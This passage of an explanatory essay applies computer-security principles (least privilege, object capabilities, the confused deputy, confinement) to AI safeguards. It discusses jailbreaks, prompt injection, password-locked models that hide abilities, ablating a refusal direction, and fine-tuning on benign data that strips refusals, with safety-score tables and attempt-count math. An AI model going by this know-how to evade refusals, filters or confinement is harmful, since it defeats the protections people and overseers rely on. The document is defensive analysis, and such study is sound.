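# Separating what an AI model can do from what it will do: capability security applied to model safeguards

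## Ability, willingness and authority

To prevent harm, companies that build AI models train them to refuse certain requests, filter their inputs and outputs, leave dangerous material out of the training data, limit which other software the models can operate, and reserve some functions for customers whose identity they have checked. A harmful act by an AI system requires the ability to do it, the willingness to do it and the authority to make it take effect, and a safeguard that removes one of these may leave the other two unchanged. Computer security has long used a related idea, the principle of least privilege, which gives each component of a system only the access its task needs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) and *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis et al., 2026) both describe attempts to apply this principle inside the language model itself.

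### Models, prompts, tools and agents

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, to improve the output, and the weights store whatever the model learns. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) explains that such models learn from data, whereas ordinary software follows hand-written instructions. The weights therefore contain no section labelled "virology" that an engineer could delete.

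A prompt is the input a model receives, such as a question, a document or an image. Companies usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's words. Prompts change what the model does in one conversation but don't change its weights.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, after a long and expensive first stage has given it general knowledge. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology images, and developers use the same process to teach a model to refuse. If a developer publishes the weights, other people can fine-tune the model too, and some will do so to remove the refusals.

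On its own, a language model only produces text. To let it act, programmers surround it with ordinary software, called a scaffold, that looks for commands in the model's output and carries them out. Each function the scaffold offers, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message, is called a tool. An agent is a model in such a scaffold, working towards a goal over many steps with little human oversight. Some agents can use a keyboard and mouse, so in principle they can do whatever a remote worker can, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026).

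### An office assistant

Suppose a company that makes diagnostic tests gives its staff an assistant of this kind. It reads the company's mail, pays invoices through the accounting system, and answers questions on biology and software. One morning a fraudster posing as a regular supplier sends a message with new bank details and a request for €40,000 by noon.

The fraudster gets the money only if three conditions hold. The model must be able to read the message, find the open invoice and fill in the payment form. It must be willing to go along with the request. And the accounting system must accept a payment to an unfamiliar account on the assistant's instruction alone. A model that is too weak can't fill in the form, and one trained to stop at changed bank details writes back with a question. If the accounting system pays only into accounts that a person has already approved, even a skilled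 and thoroughly deceived model can produce only a rejected payment order.

In general terms:

- Ability is what someone can get a model to produce with a stated amount of effort, counted in prompts, data and compute (processing power).
- Willingness is a model's trained disposition to use an ability when asked or when pursuing a task. The word implies nothing about wants or feelings.
- Authority is the range of effects that a running system can cause in the world, directly or through others, with the tools and data it holds.

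An assistant's authority includes what it can bring about through others. For example, an assistant that has no payment tool but is allowed to write to the finance department in the director's name still has some authority over the company's money.

The safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), makes a similar distinction. It lists model capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. Capabilities and propensities correspond closely to ability and willingness. Affordances include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, which is authority, but also such things as the number of users and the quality of the surrounding security.

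Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define ability and willingness as distinct. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, so it can know how to instruct someone in building a bioweapon and still refrain. There is some evidence that the two also vary separately in practice. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models with tools take unsafe actions, compared each model's safety score with its rating on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language skill. The correlation was only about 0.10. This is one comparison using one rough measure of skill, but it gives buyers no reason to assume that a strong model is a safe one.

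Willingness also shifts with circumstances. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places tendencies such as risk aversion on a scale from −3 to +3 and uses system prompts to move a model along it, so a few lines of instruction can shift a tendency considerably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a related criticism of questionnaire-style safety tests, which describe a dilemma in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. An agent at work receives a stream of lunch plans, policy documents and half-relevant mail, and has to recognise the dilemma for itself. The office assistant might answer consistently that it would never pay a suspicious invoice, then fail to notice that the invoice it is handling is suspicious. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that how far answers carry over to agents is an open empirical question.

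### Questions with two uses

The assistant also answers questions, which raises a different problem. Some knowledge and skills are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. An explanation of how a virus enters human cells helps a scientist design a diagnostic test, but it might also help someone who wants to make a more dangerous virus. Similarly, someone who learns of a flaw in a program can patch it or exploit it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that removing all dual-use material from training would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Roland and colleagues describe the developer's choice as all-or-nothing: deploy the ability to everyone and accept the misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefit.

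The assistant needs hardly any authority to do harm this way, because it only shows text to a person, who then acts on it. The amount of harm depends on uplift, which is the help a system gives a malicious user beyond what other sources already offer. Researchers estimate it with uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with the model and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. A model that recites a public encyclopedia gives little uplift, even on an alarming subject. Rauba and colleagues attribute the danger to explanation, because a model can take a reader step by step through information that exists elsewhere but used to require years of education to understand.

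A user whose request is refused may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model or its filters to allow what their makers meant them to block. Bengio and colleagues report that such attacks have become harder, though rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps still sometimes works. A successful jailbreak changes the model's willingness or gets past a filter, and the ability it exposes was already in the weights.

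### Two meanings of "capability"

AI researchers would normally say "capability" where the last few paragraphs say "ability", but computer security uses the same word for something else. In AI, a capability is a skill. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". In computer security, a capability is a grant of access, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. An order to "cut the assistant's capabilities" could therefore mean making it worse at biology or disconnecting it from the accounting system. Even Roland and colleagues, who write about access control and cite the least-privilege principle from computer security, use "capability" to mean the ability to perform a type of task. Using "ability" for the skill and "object capability" for the grant of access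 avoids the confusion.

Authority is easier to determine than ability. An administrator can look up whether the assistant has a connection to the accounting system, but testers can only find out what a model is able to do by testing it, and the result depends on how hard they try.

### What "cannot" means

Elicitation means using prompts or further training to bring out an ability that a model does not show by default. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods. Testers can prompt a "helpful-only" model (a version that does not refuse), perhaps in a scaffold, or they can fine-tune a model on the specific dangerous task.

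The dependence on effort shows up even in formal definitions. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model $M$ has the capability $\psi$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P_M}\left[m_\psi(M; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

Here $q$ is a query from the distribution $Q$, $p$ is a prompt from the distribution $P_M$, $m_\psi$ is the score for the behaviour in question, and $\tau$ is a baseline that the average score has to clear, even after small changes of wording. $P_M$ reflects the tester's effort at prompting, so the same weights may fall short of $\tau$ with a hurried user's prompts but clear it with a specialist's best attempts. The paper then distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (directly adjusting the model's internal activity) can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training.

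Recovering latent abilities can take very little training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and Roger fine-tuned models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough for full recovery. The same training could also bring back other hidden abilities, including some behind a different password. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, in models with millions or billions, recovered up to half of the performance gap under study. *Bits That Count* measured how much generalizable information a model takes in during training, to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. Where the ability already existed,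 a few bits of information in a single example could in many cases unlock a large fraction of the model's best performance.

"This model cannot do X" means that nobody got it to do X with the effort spent. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) points to numerous cases in which people brought out abilities that earlier users had missed, sometimes long after a model's release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Better elicitation can only raise the known minimum of what a model can do. Greenblatt and Roger add that fine-tuning may be unreliable when no good demonstrations exist, for instance because the model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people who would write them. This limitation becomes more serious as models improve.

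With enough data and compute, someone could teach almost any model almost anything, so it is more useful to judge a model's ability by how hard it is to get help from it compared with getting the same help from a different model, a textbook or a hired specialist. If a safeguard means that getting weapons knowledge from a model takes months of skilled work instead of one clever prompt, it has meaningfully reduced the model's ability, even though enough work would still overcome it.

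Evaluators have to state the budget they used to elicit an ability. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences of restricted text, about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which they say represents a limited adversary. With much more data or compute, they expect partial recovery even from models that never saw the restricted material. The European code ties the budget to the threat, and calls for developers to match the elicitation that the misuse actors in a given scenario could manage. It also calls for evaluators to have the resources to find and fix "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates", since a tester who skips that step measures willingness and reports it as ability.

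### What a safeguard takes away, and what decides

The safeguards can be sorted by whether they take away ability, willingness or authority. They can also be sorted by what makes the decision: the model itself, a separate classifier (a second model that labels text as acceptable or not), fixed code, or an identity check.

The kind of decider matters because each kind fails differently. Persuasive text can sway a model and sometimes a classifier. It has no effect on code that checks an account number against a list, but that code will also reject a legitimate new supplier who is not yet on the list. An identity check fails when an attacker uses a stolen login or a verified customer has bad intentions. Rauba and colleagues make a finer distinction between the signals a system measures, the rule that turns those signals into a decision, and the mechanism that enforces the decision. A strong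 mechanism gives little protection if the rule relies on a signal the attacker controls, such as the wording of the request.

| Control | How it works | What it takes away | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fine-tuning teaches the model to decline | Willingness | The model |
| Classifiers | A filter stops a request or an answer | Authority: the answer never reaches the user | A separate trained model |
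| Data filtering | Developers remove documents before training | Ability, up to the cost of relearning | The developer's filter, before the model exists |
| Unlearning | Developers change the weights to erase chosen knowledge | Ability in intention, often only willingness | The developer, after training |
| Switchable modules | Part of the network holds one subject and can be off | Ability, in that deployment | The operator's code |
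| Tool restrictions | The scaffold withholds or limits tools | Authority | Fixed code |
| Access tiers | Verified users get more than others | Whatever the lower tier lacks | An identity check |

Some of these placements are arguable. A classifier limits authority because it blocks the model's answers from reaching the user without changing the model's ability or willingness to produce them. But it depends on a trained model's judgement, which can be wrong. Switching off a module removes an ability only for people who cannot turn it back on, which anyone with the complete weights can do.

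Unlearning is the entry whose name least matches its effect. The Frontier Model Forum classifies it as "capability limitation", together with data filtering, but warns that fine-tuning on small datasets may restore the lost knowledge with relatively modest effort. Roland and colleagues say that a few examples can rapidly bring the knowledge back. An ability that returns so easily was still in the weights, much like the abilities that Greenblatt and Roger hid behind a password. Unlearning removed the model's disposition to show the ability, and a developer who counts that as lost ability will expect it to withstand attackers whom it only delays.

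## Least privilege and object capabilities in computer security

The main ideas about limiting a program's authority date from the 1960s and 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and a faulty or hostile program could read or destroy other users' files. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight design principles for such machines. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the paper offered rules that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of the eight apply directly to AI safeguards.

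Least privilege applies to users as well as programs. Its main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. It also helps investigators, who have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, crash recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's rights may have changed since.

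Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it, so that mistakes are easier to notice. A legitimate user left off a list of permitted people soon complains, but if a designer leaves someone off a list of forbidden people, no one notices and the gap stays open.

Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that one deception or breach of trust is not enough to gain access. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes. The diagnostics company could apply it by requiring a second employee to approve any new bank account before its office assistant can send money there.

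Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the work factor, a principle from physical security that compares the resources needed to get round a barrier with those the attacker has. They thought it fitted computers imperfectly. When a mechanism is sound, systematic attack may be logically unable to defeat it. The attacker then has to find a programming error or wait for a hardware fault, and the time this takes is hard to estimate. The work factor fits a neural network somewhat better, because evaluators can measure how much fine-tuning is needed to recover an ability.

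### The access matrix

A security designer needs some way to write down who may do what. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, proposed a table called the access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject, which is a program or user that acts, and each column to an object, which is something that needs protection. Here is a matrix for three programs and three files at the diagnostics company:

| | Inbox | Supplier list | Ledger |
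|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | read, write | | |
| Assistant | read | read | write |
| Audit program | | read | read |

Six of the table's nine cells contain rights. A machine with 1,000 programs and 100,000 files would need 100 million cells, nearly all empty, so real systems store only the filled cells, in one of two ways.

One way to store the table is by column. The ledger's column lists the assistant, which may write, and the audit program, which may read. A system that keeps this list with the ledger and checks it at each request is using an access control list. The other way is by row. The assistant's row lists the inbox, the supplier list and the ledger, and its rights to each. A system that keeps this list with the assistant is using capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder compare an access control list to a shop clerk's list of credit customers, and a capability, which they also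 call a ticket, to the key of a locked door. They observe that most real systems use both, with a list at the point where people log in and capabilities underneath.

Capabilities are older than the matrix. In *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on secure programming, Miller (2006) traces them to a design that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn presented in 1965 and published in 1966. Each computation had a list of the objects it could use and what it could do with each.

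The rows and the columns contain the same facts, but they lead to different results when programs act on behalf of other people.

### The compiler and the billing file

In 1988 Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. It went as follows:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the machine, in a directory called SYSX.
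2. The staff wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in that directory, (SYSX)STAT, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
4. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed (SYSX)BILL.
5. The compiler passed that name to the operating system. The compiler had a licence for SYSX, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

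The compiler used its own permission to write to the file the user had named. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file.

The obvious fixes don't work well. If the compiler rejects file names outside the user's own directory, it also blocks legitimate output to other directories. The compiler could reject BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and the staff kept adding more. Tymshare tried a new system call that let a program choose between its two sources of authority before opening a file. But some applications needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protecting.

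Hardy's solution was to have the user pass a reference to the file in place of its name. In pseudocode, the two designs look like this:

```
# the user passes a name
compile(source, debug_name):
    open(debug_name).write(debug_output)
    open("(SYSX)STAT").write(statistics)

# the user passes a reference
compile(source, debug_file):
    debug_file.write(debug_output)
    stat_file.write(statistics)    # given to the compiler at installation
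```

In the second version, `debug_file` both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who has no reference to BILL cannot make the compiler write to it by typing its name. The compiler also no longer needs a licence for the whole directory, only a standing right to the statistics file.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. The original compiler had ambient authority over SYSX because it only named a file, and the system allowed or refused the request based on rights the compiler hadn't specified. Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page lead an AI agent to misuse its access, has much the same structure, with the agent in the compiler's place.

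Confusion is still possible with references, since a badly written compiler could send the debugging output to `stat_file`. Miller and colleagues compare this to a person who has separate keys but tries each one in every door. They claim only that references let a programmer keep each right attached to its purpose, which ambient authority doesn't allow.

### How a program obtains a reference

In the object-capability model, a system consists of objects, each of which combines some code with a set of references to other objects. One object can affect another only by sending it a message along a reference. The model then restricts how an object can come to hold a reference in the first place. Miller gives four ways:

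- Initial conditions: the object already held the reference when the system started.
- Parenthood: the object creates another object, and at that moment holds the only reference to it.
- Endowment: an object that already holds the reference creates a new object and builds the reference into it.
- Introduction: an object that holds references to two others sends one of them a reference to the other.

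Initial conditions need no code. The other three each take a line:

```
notepad = new Notepad()              # parenthood: the creator now holds notepad
assistant = new Assistant(ledger)    # endowment: the assistant starts with the ledger
audit.inspect(ledger)                # introduction: the audit program receives the ledger
```

It follows that two groups of objects with no references between them can never become connected, because no object can pass a reference from one group to the other. To find out whether the assistant could ever reach the payroll, an administrator can draw the references as arrows and look for a path. If there is no path, the assistant can't reach the payroll by sending messages, whatever its code does and however someone words an email to it.

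The guarantee depends on the programming language or operating system ruling out every other route. C++ fails because it lets a program turn an ordinary number into a reference. Java and Smalltalk, in their standard forms, have global variables that any part of a program can change, so two objects can communicate without a reference between them. Java also lets loaded code reach some powerful system functions by name, and whoever loads the code can't withhold them. Miller describes these features as departures from good object-oriented practice in any case, and several research projects have produced restricted versions of existing languages that leave them out.

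### Weakening and withdrawing access

A plain reference gives full and permanent use of the object it points to. This is often too much. The assistant needs to pay invoices, but a reference to the ledger would let it make any payment at all. The remedy is attenuation, which means deriving a weaker permission from a stronger one before passing it on. The programmer writes a small object that holds the strong reference and forwards only some requests:

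```
make_limited_payer(ledger, approved_accounts, budget):
    pay(account, amount):
        if account not in approved_accounts: refuse
        if amount <= 0 or amount > budget: refuse
        budget = budget - amount
        ledger.pay(account, amount)
    return pay
```

The assistant receives only `pay`. If the budget is €1,000, the fraudster's request for €40,000 fails, and so would a series of forty requests for €1,000, because the budget is a running total. Without the test for amounts of zero or less, a "payment" of minus €50,000 would raise the budget. The list has to contain bank accounts rather than supplier names, because a fraudster could use a real supplier's name.

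Revocation uses the same technique. David Redell described it in 1974, and Miller calls it the caretaker pattern:

```
make_revocable(target):
    enabled = true
    forward(message):
        if enabled: return target.receive(message)
        else: refuse
    switch_off():
        enabled = false
    return forward, switch_off
```

The administrator gives `forward` to the assistant and keeps `switch_off`. If the assistant has passed `forward` to other programs, `switch_off` stops them from using it as well.

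The assistant can bypass the caretaker from then on if the target replies to a message with a direct reference to itself. Miller's answer is a membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it, in either direction, in its own caretaker, with one switch for all of them. A membrane lets ordinary data through unwrapped, so the switch cannot take back a bank balance that the assistant has already read.

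### Permission and authority

An access matrix would not properly represent either the limited payer or the caretaker. It would correctly record that the assistant has no right to the ledger, but the assistant can still cause payments. Miller therefore separates permission, which is direct access to an object, from authority, which also covers effects caused through others.

In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to the Unix system file /etc/passwd. A second program, Bob, doesn't, but Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob sends. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without having permission, which an auditor who looks only at permissions will miss.

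Working out a program's authority exactly is impractical, because it depends on how every program along the way will behave. Miller uses upper bounds instead:

$$\text{EA} \subseteq \text{BA} \subseteq \text{TA}$$

EA, eventual authority, is everything the program will ever be able to bring about. TA is a bound on EA based only on topology, the pattern of references, under the assumption that every object may use and pass on anything it can. BA is a tighter bound that also accounts for the known behaviour of some objects. Effects outside either bound can't happen under the system's ordinary rules. TA is easy to compute but includes many effects that can't happen. For the assistant, it would include unlimited access to the ledger, because a path of references leads there through the payer. An analyst who has read the payer's code can use BA and conclude that the assistant can pay approved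 accounts up to the budget.

Miller recommends the topological bound for any object whose behaviour the analyst has no reason to rely on. A language model is such an object, since nobody can read its weights the way a programmer reads the payer's few lines. It is safest to assume that the model will at some point use every reference it holds in the worst possible way, and that any tighter limit has to come from ordinary code around it.

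Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and considers the difference enormous.

Miller's definitions were informal. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal ones for a small object-oriented language and worked out how the bounds relate to each other.

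### Objections to capabilities

Capabilities had acquired a poor reputation by the time Miller and colleagues wrote their paper, and they answer three common objections.

Miller and colleagues dispute the view that capabilities and access control lists are equivalent because both come from the same matrix. They argue that the matrix is a snapshot, and that the two kinds of system differ in how its cells change. An access control list has to name its subjects. That is manageable for a few hundred employees but awkward for programs that start and stop all day, so in practice such systems assign rights to user accounts, and every program a person runs gets all of that person's rights. A capability system can give each running copy of a program its own short list of capabilities. As the paper acknowledges, this is an argument about practice. The matrix allows an access control list to name individual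 running programs, but in 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no system that did this.

Another objection was that capabilities can't stop rights from spreading. In 1984 the security researcher W. E. Boebert gave an example with two levels of secrecy. A program at the lower level has a capability to write to a low-level file, and it stores that capability in the file. A program at the upper level can read the file, so it obtains the capability and uses it to write secrets to the lower level. Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject its premise, that a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. Nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so they can let the upper-level program read lower-level data without letting it read capabilities.

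The objection does hold where a capability is just a string of characters. Many web services, for example, issue access keys that anyone who copies them can use. If the office assistant can see such a key in its instructions, it can also put the key in an email.

Critics also said that nobody can revoke a capability. Miller and colleagues concede that this is literally true because the holder keeps the reference, but they note that a caretaker can make the reference useless.

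The replies do not remove the difficulty of auditing access. An access control list shows an administrator at once who can use a file. In a capability system full of forwarders, the list of direct holders omits everyone who has access through a caretaker, and Miller acknowledges that following good practice can make such an audit meaningless. Saltzer and Schroeder had also warned that it can be hard to establish who is accountable when access depends only on holding a ticket. Hardy, an advocate of capabilities, also had a stake in the matter as senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the KeyKOS operating system. *The Confused Deputy* reports excellent performance for that company's own product.

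### What a program knows and says

References limit what a program can access, but they do much less to restrict its use of information it already holds or what it sends to parties it is allowed to communicate with.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't send the data to the program's owner. If the program calculates taxes, for example, the customer could block all files and messages. But the owner still receives a bill for the service, and the program could encode the customer's income in the amount. It could also send a signal by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which another of the owner's programs could detect from changes in the machine's speed.

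Lampson sorts such leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and other stored data that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist for good reasons but can carry extra information. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were never meant for communication. Storage channels are fairly easy to secure once someone has identified them all. Lampson suggests letting the customer determine the bill from published prices, with the service free to reject the job. Blocking covert channels requires a supervising program that slows the work down or adds dummy disk activity, which may be inefficient. A more efficient option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

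Miller solves part of this problem with capabilities. The customer receives only the program's code and chooses which references to start it with, so the program has no hidden connection to its owner. Miller explicitly excludes covert channels. The method also fails if the program runs on its owner's machine, as many AI companies' models do, because the customer can't see what else the program is connected to.

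Controlling references does not control access to data. In Miller's terms, access to data is limited by knowledge, not permission. A program that can work out a number has it, whether the number is 7 or someone's private key. A language model's knowledge is in its weights, so the diagnostics company's assistant could still answer a malicious employee's question about viruses even if all its tools were removed.

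That answer travels through a legitimate channel, as Lampson's bill does, but this channel can carry far more information. A standard form can limit the information hidden in a bill to a few bits or tens of bits, but an answer of a few bits would seldom be useful. Lampson's other remedy works only if the customer can calculate the correct bill beforehand, and a user who could work out an answer about virology beforehand would not need to ask. Preventing this kind of harm requires either judging the content of the answer or ensuring that the model lacks the knowledge, which is the aim of applying least privilege inside the neural network.

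## Refusal training and what it leaves in place

The simplest way to screen a model's answers is to train the model itself to decline certain requests. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of making models harmless. Refusal training makes the model less willing to answer those requests but leaves the ability to answer them in its weights.

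### How developers train a model to refuse

After its first stage of training, a model only continues text. It follows a question about nerve agents with whatever plausibly comes next, as it would any other question. Developers then train it to refuse some requests, usually in two stages.

They begin with supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write out requests together with the responses they want, and for a harmful request the response is typically a short apology and a refusal. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower this quantity:

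$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the written response, and $P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the response's next token, $y_t$, given the request and the response's earlier tokens. If the model gives the opening word of the refusal a probability of 1%, that word adds about 4.6 to the total. Once training has raised the probability to 90%, the word adds about 0.1.

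Written examples can't cover every request, so developers go on to train with preferences. Raters compare two responses to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rated responses more likely. Since about 2022 developers have replaced many of the human ratings with written rules, and a model grades each response against the text of the rules. A common form of the objective is

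$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

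Neither formula has a term for the knowledge stored in the model's weights. A well-worded refusal gets the full reward regardless of what the weights still contain, and the penalty discourages changing the model more than the reward requires.

Flat refusal works badly for dual-use questions because a scientist and an attacker may type the same sentence. One remedy is to vet users and give those who pass a more permissive model. OpenAI tried another in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which judges the answer instead of the request. Training penalises responses that break the safety rules, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and scores safe responses by how helpful they are. A refusal can still score well if the model explains why it is refusing and offers a safe alternative. If asked how a virus enters human cells, a model trained this way might explain the biology at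 textbook level but leave out laboratory instructions.

OpenAI reported that this made its models safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and considerably more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. But the model still has to judge correctly which answers to allow, and a patient user can collect several permitted answers and combine them.

### Evidence that the ability remains

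In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open models on harmful and harmless requests. At any one point in the network, this activity is a list of several thousand numbers, and a "direction" is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. They found that one direction largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it mostly stopped the models from refusing and barely changed their general skills, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Researchers have also captured other concepts with a single direction, including truthfulness and sentiment, as Dang, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Beyond forgetting* (2026).

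*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al.) compares the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its counterpart without safety training assign to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differ sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training mainly changed how the model begins its answers.

Guo and colleagues tested how little it takes to undo refusal training. They fine-tuned 13 open models, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmless question-and-answer samples formatted in a particular way. They also fine-tuned three commercial models, two from Google and one from OpenAI, on the full dataset the samples came from. They then tested each model on harmful requests from three standard test sets. The table gives safety scores, in percent, for four of the models before and after fine-tuning; a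 higher score means more of the responses were safe.

| Model | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4 → 33.7 | 78.9 → 13.6 | 92.1 → 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 → 65.8 | 64.1 → 28.6 | 95.5 → 58.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 99.6 → 43.5 | 85.5 → 24.1 | 99.1 → 45.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.6 → 54.0 | 76.8 → 41.4 | 97.0 → 52.1 |

None of the training samples contained anything harmful, so a provider that screens customers' training data for dangerous content would find little. The models also could not have learned the harmful material in their answers from these samples.

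Guo and colleagues attribute the effect to the special formatting, and their comparison supports this on two of the three test sets. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score only to 88.5 on AdvBench and 79.4 on HEx-PHI. On Sorry-Bench, however, ordinary fine-tuning alone lowered the same model's score from 78.9 to 34.8, and it lowered Qwen2-7B's score further than the special formatting did. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on radiology reports might therefore accidentally remove some of the model's refusals.

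The experiment has limits too. The commercial models were small and inexpensive, and Guo and colleagues did not try to preserve the models' general usefulness. A lower safety score means that a model answered more harmful requests, but the answers might not have given anyone much uplift.

Guo and colleagues suggest that refusal may rest heavily on memorised sequences of words. More recent work on the internal activity complicates that picture. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wanted to know whether "I don't know" and "I won't help with that" come from the same process. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for that of a real private individual. The remaining two are near-copies that the model ought to answer.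 For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in internal activity between the refused prompts and their answerable copies:

$$d = \mathbb{E}_i\left[h(x_i^{\text{refused}}) - h(x_i^{\text{answerable}})\right]$$

where $h$ is the activity at a given layer of the network. This gives one direction for ignorance and one for policy. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the two directions had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best, across three models and a further-trained version of each. The differences between the two kinds of refusal emerged mostly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

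A simple classifier trained to recognise policy refusals from a model's internal activity also recognised refusals from ignorance, with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals from ignorance recognised policy refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. So these models represent something about why they refuse, which a memorised apology would not require. But their internal representations of "can't" and "won't" overlap considerably, and an evaluator who finds a refusal signal inside a model does not yet know whether the model lacks the knowledge. The models were fairly small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and the 213 sets include only prompts on which all the models behaved as intended, so they leave out borderline requests, the cases of most interest.

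### Repeated attempts

An attacker who has no access to the weights and no permission to fine-tune can still try again. Suppose a model wrongly complies with a harmful request with probability $p$, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of $p = 0.001$, which would be an excellent test result, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$ chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at 693 attempts and reaches 95% at about 3,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of roughly one in 100,000.

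Real attempts are seldom independent, and assuming that they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that out of 1,000 different harmful requests, one always works and the other 999 never do. The average failure rate is again 0.1%. An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request has a 0.1% chance of success, however many times they send it. An attacker who would accept any of the answers can try each request once and is certain to succeed. Test reports usually give the average, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

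Attackers also learn which wordings come close, which raises their chance of success. If that chance starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every hundred attempts, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 99.6%. A provider can counter this by limiting the number of attempts, $n$. If it closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, each account has about a 2% chance of success at the initial 0.1% rate, and the attacker needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. If a model's weights are public, the provider can't count or limit attempts.

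### When nobody asks for harm

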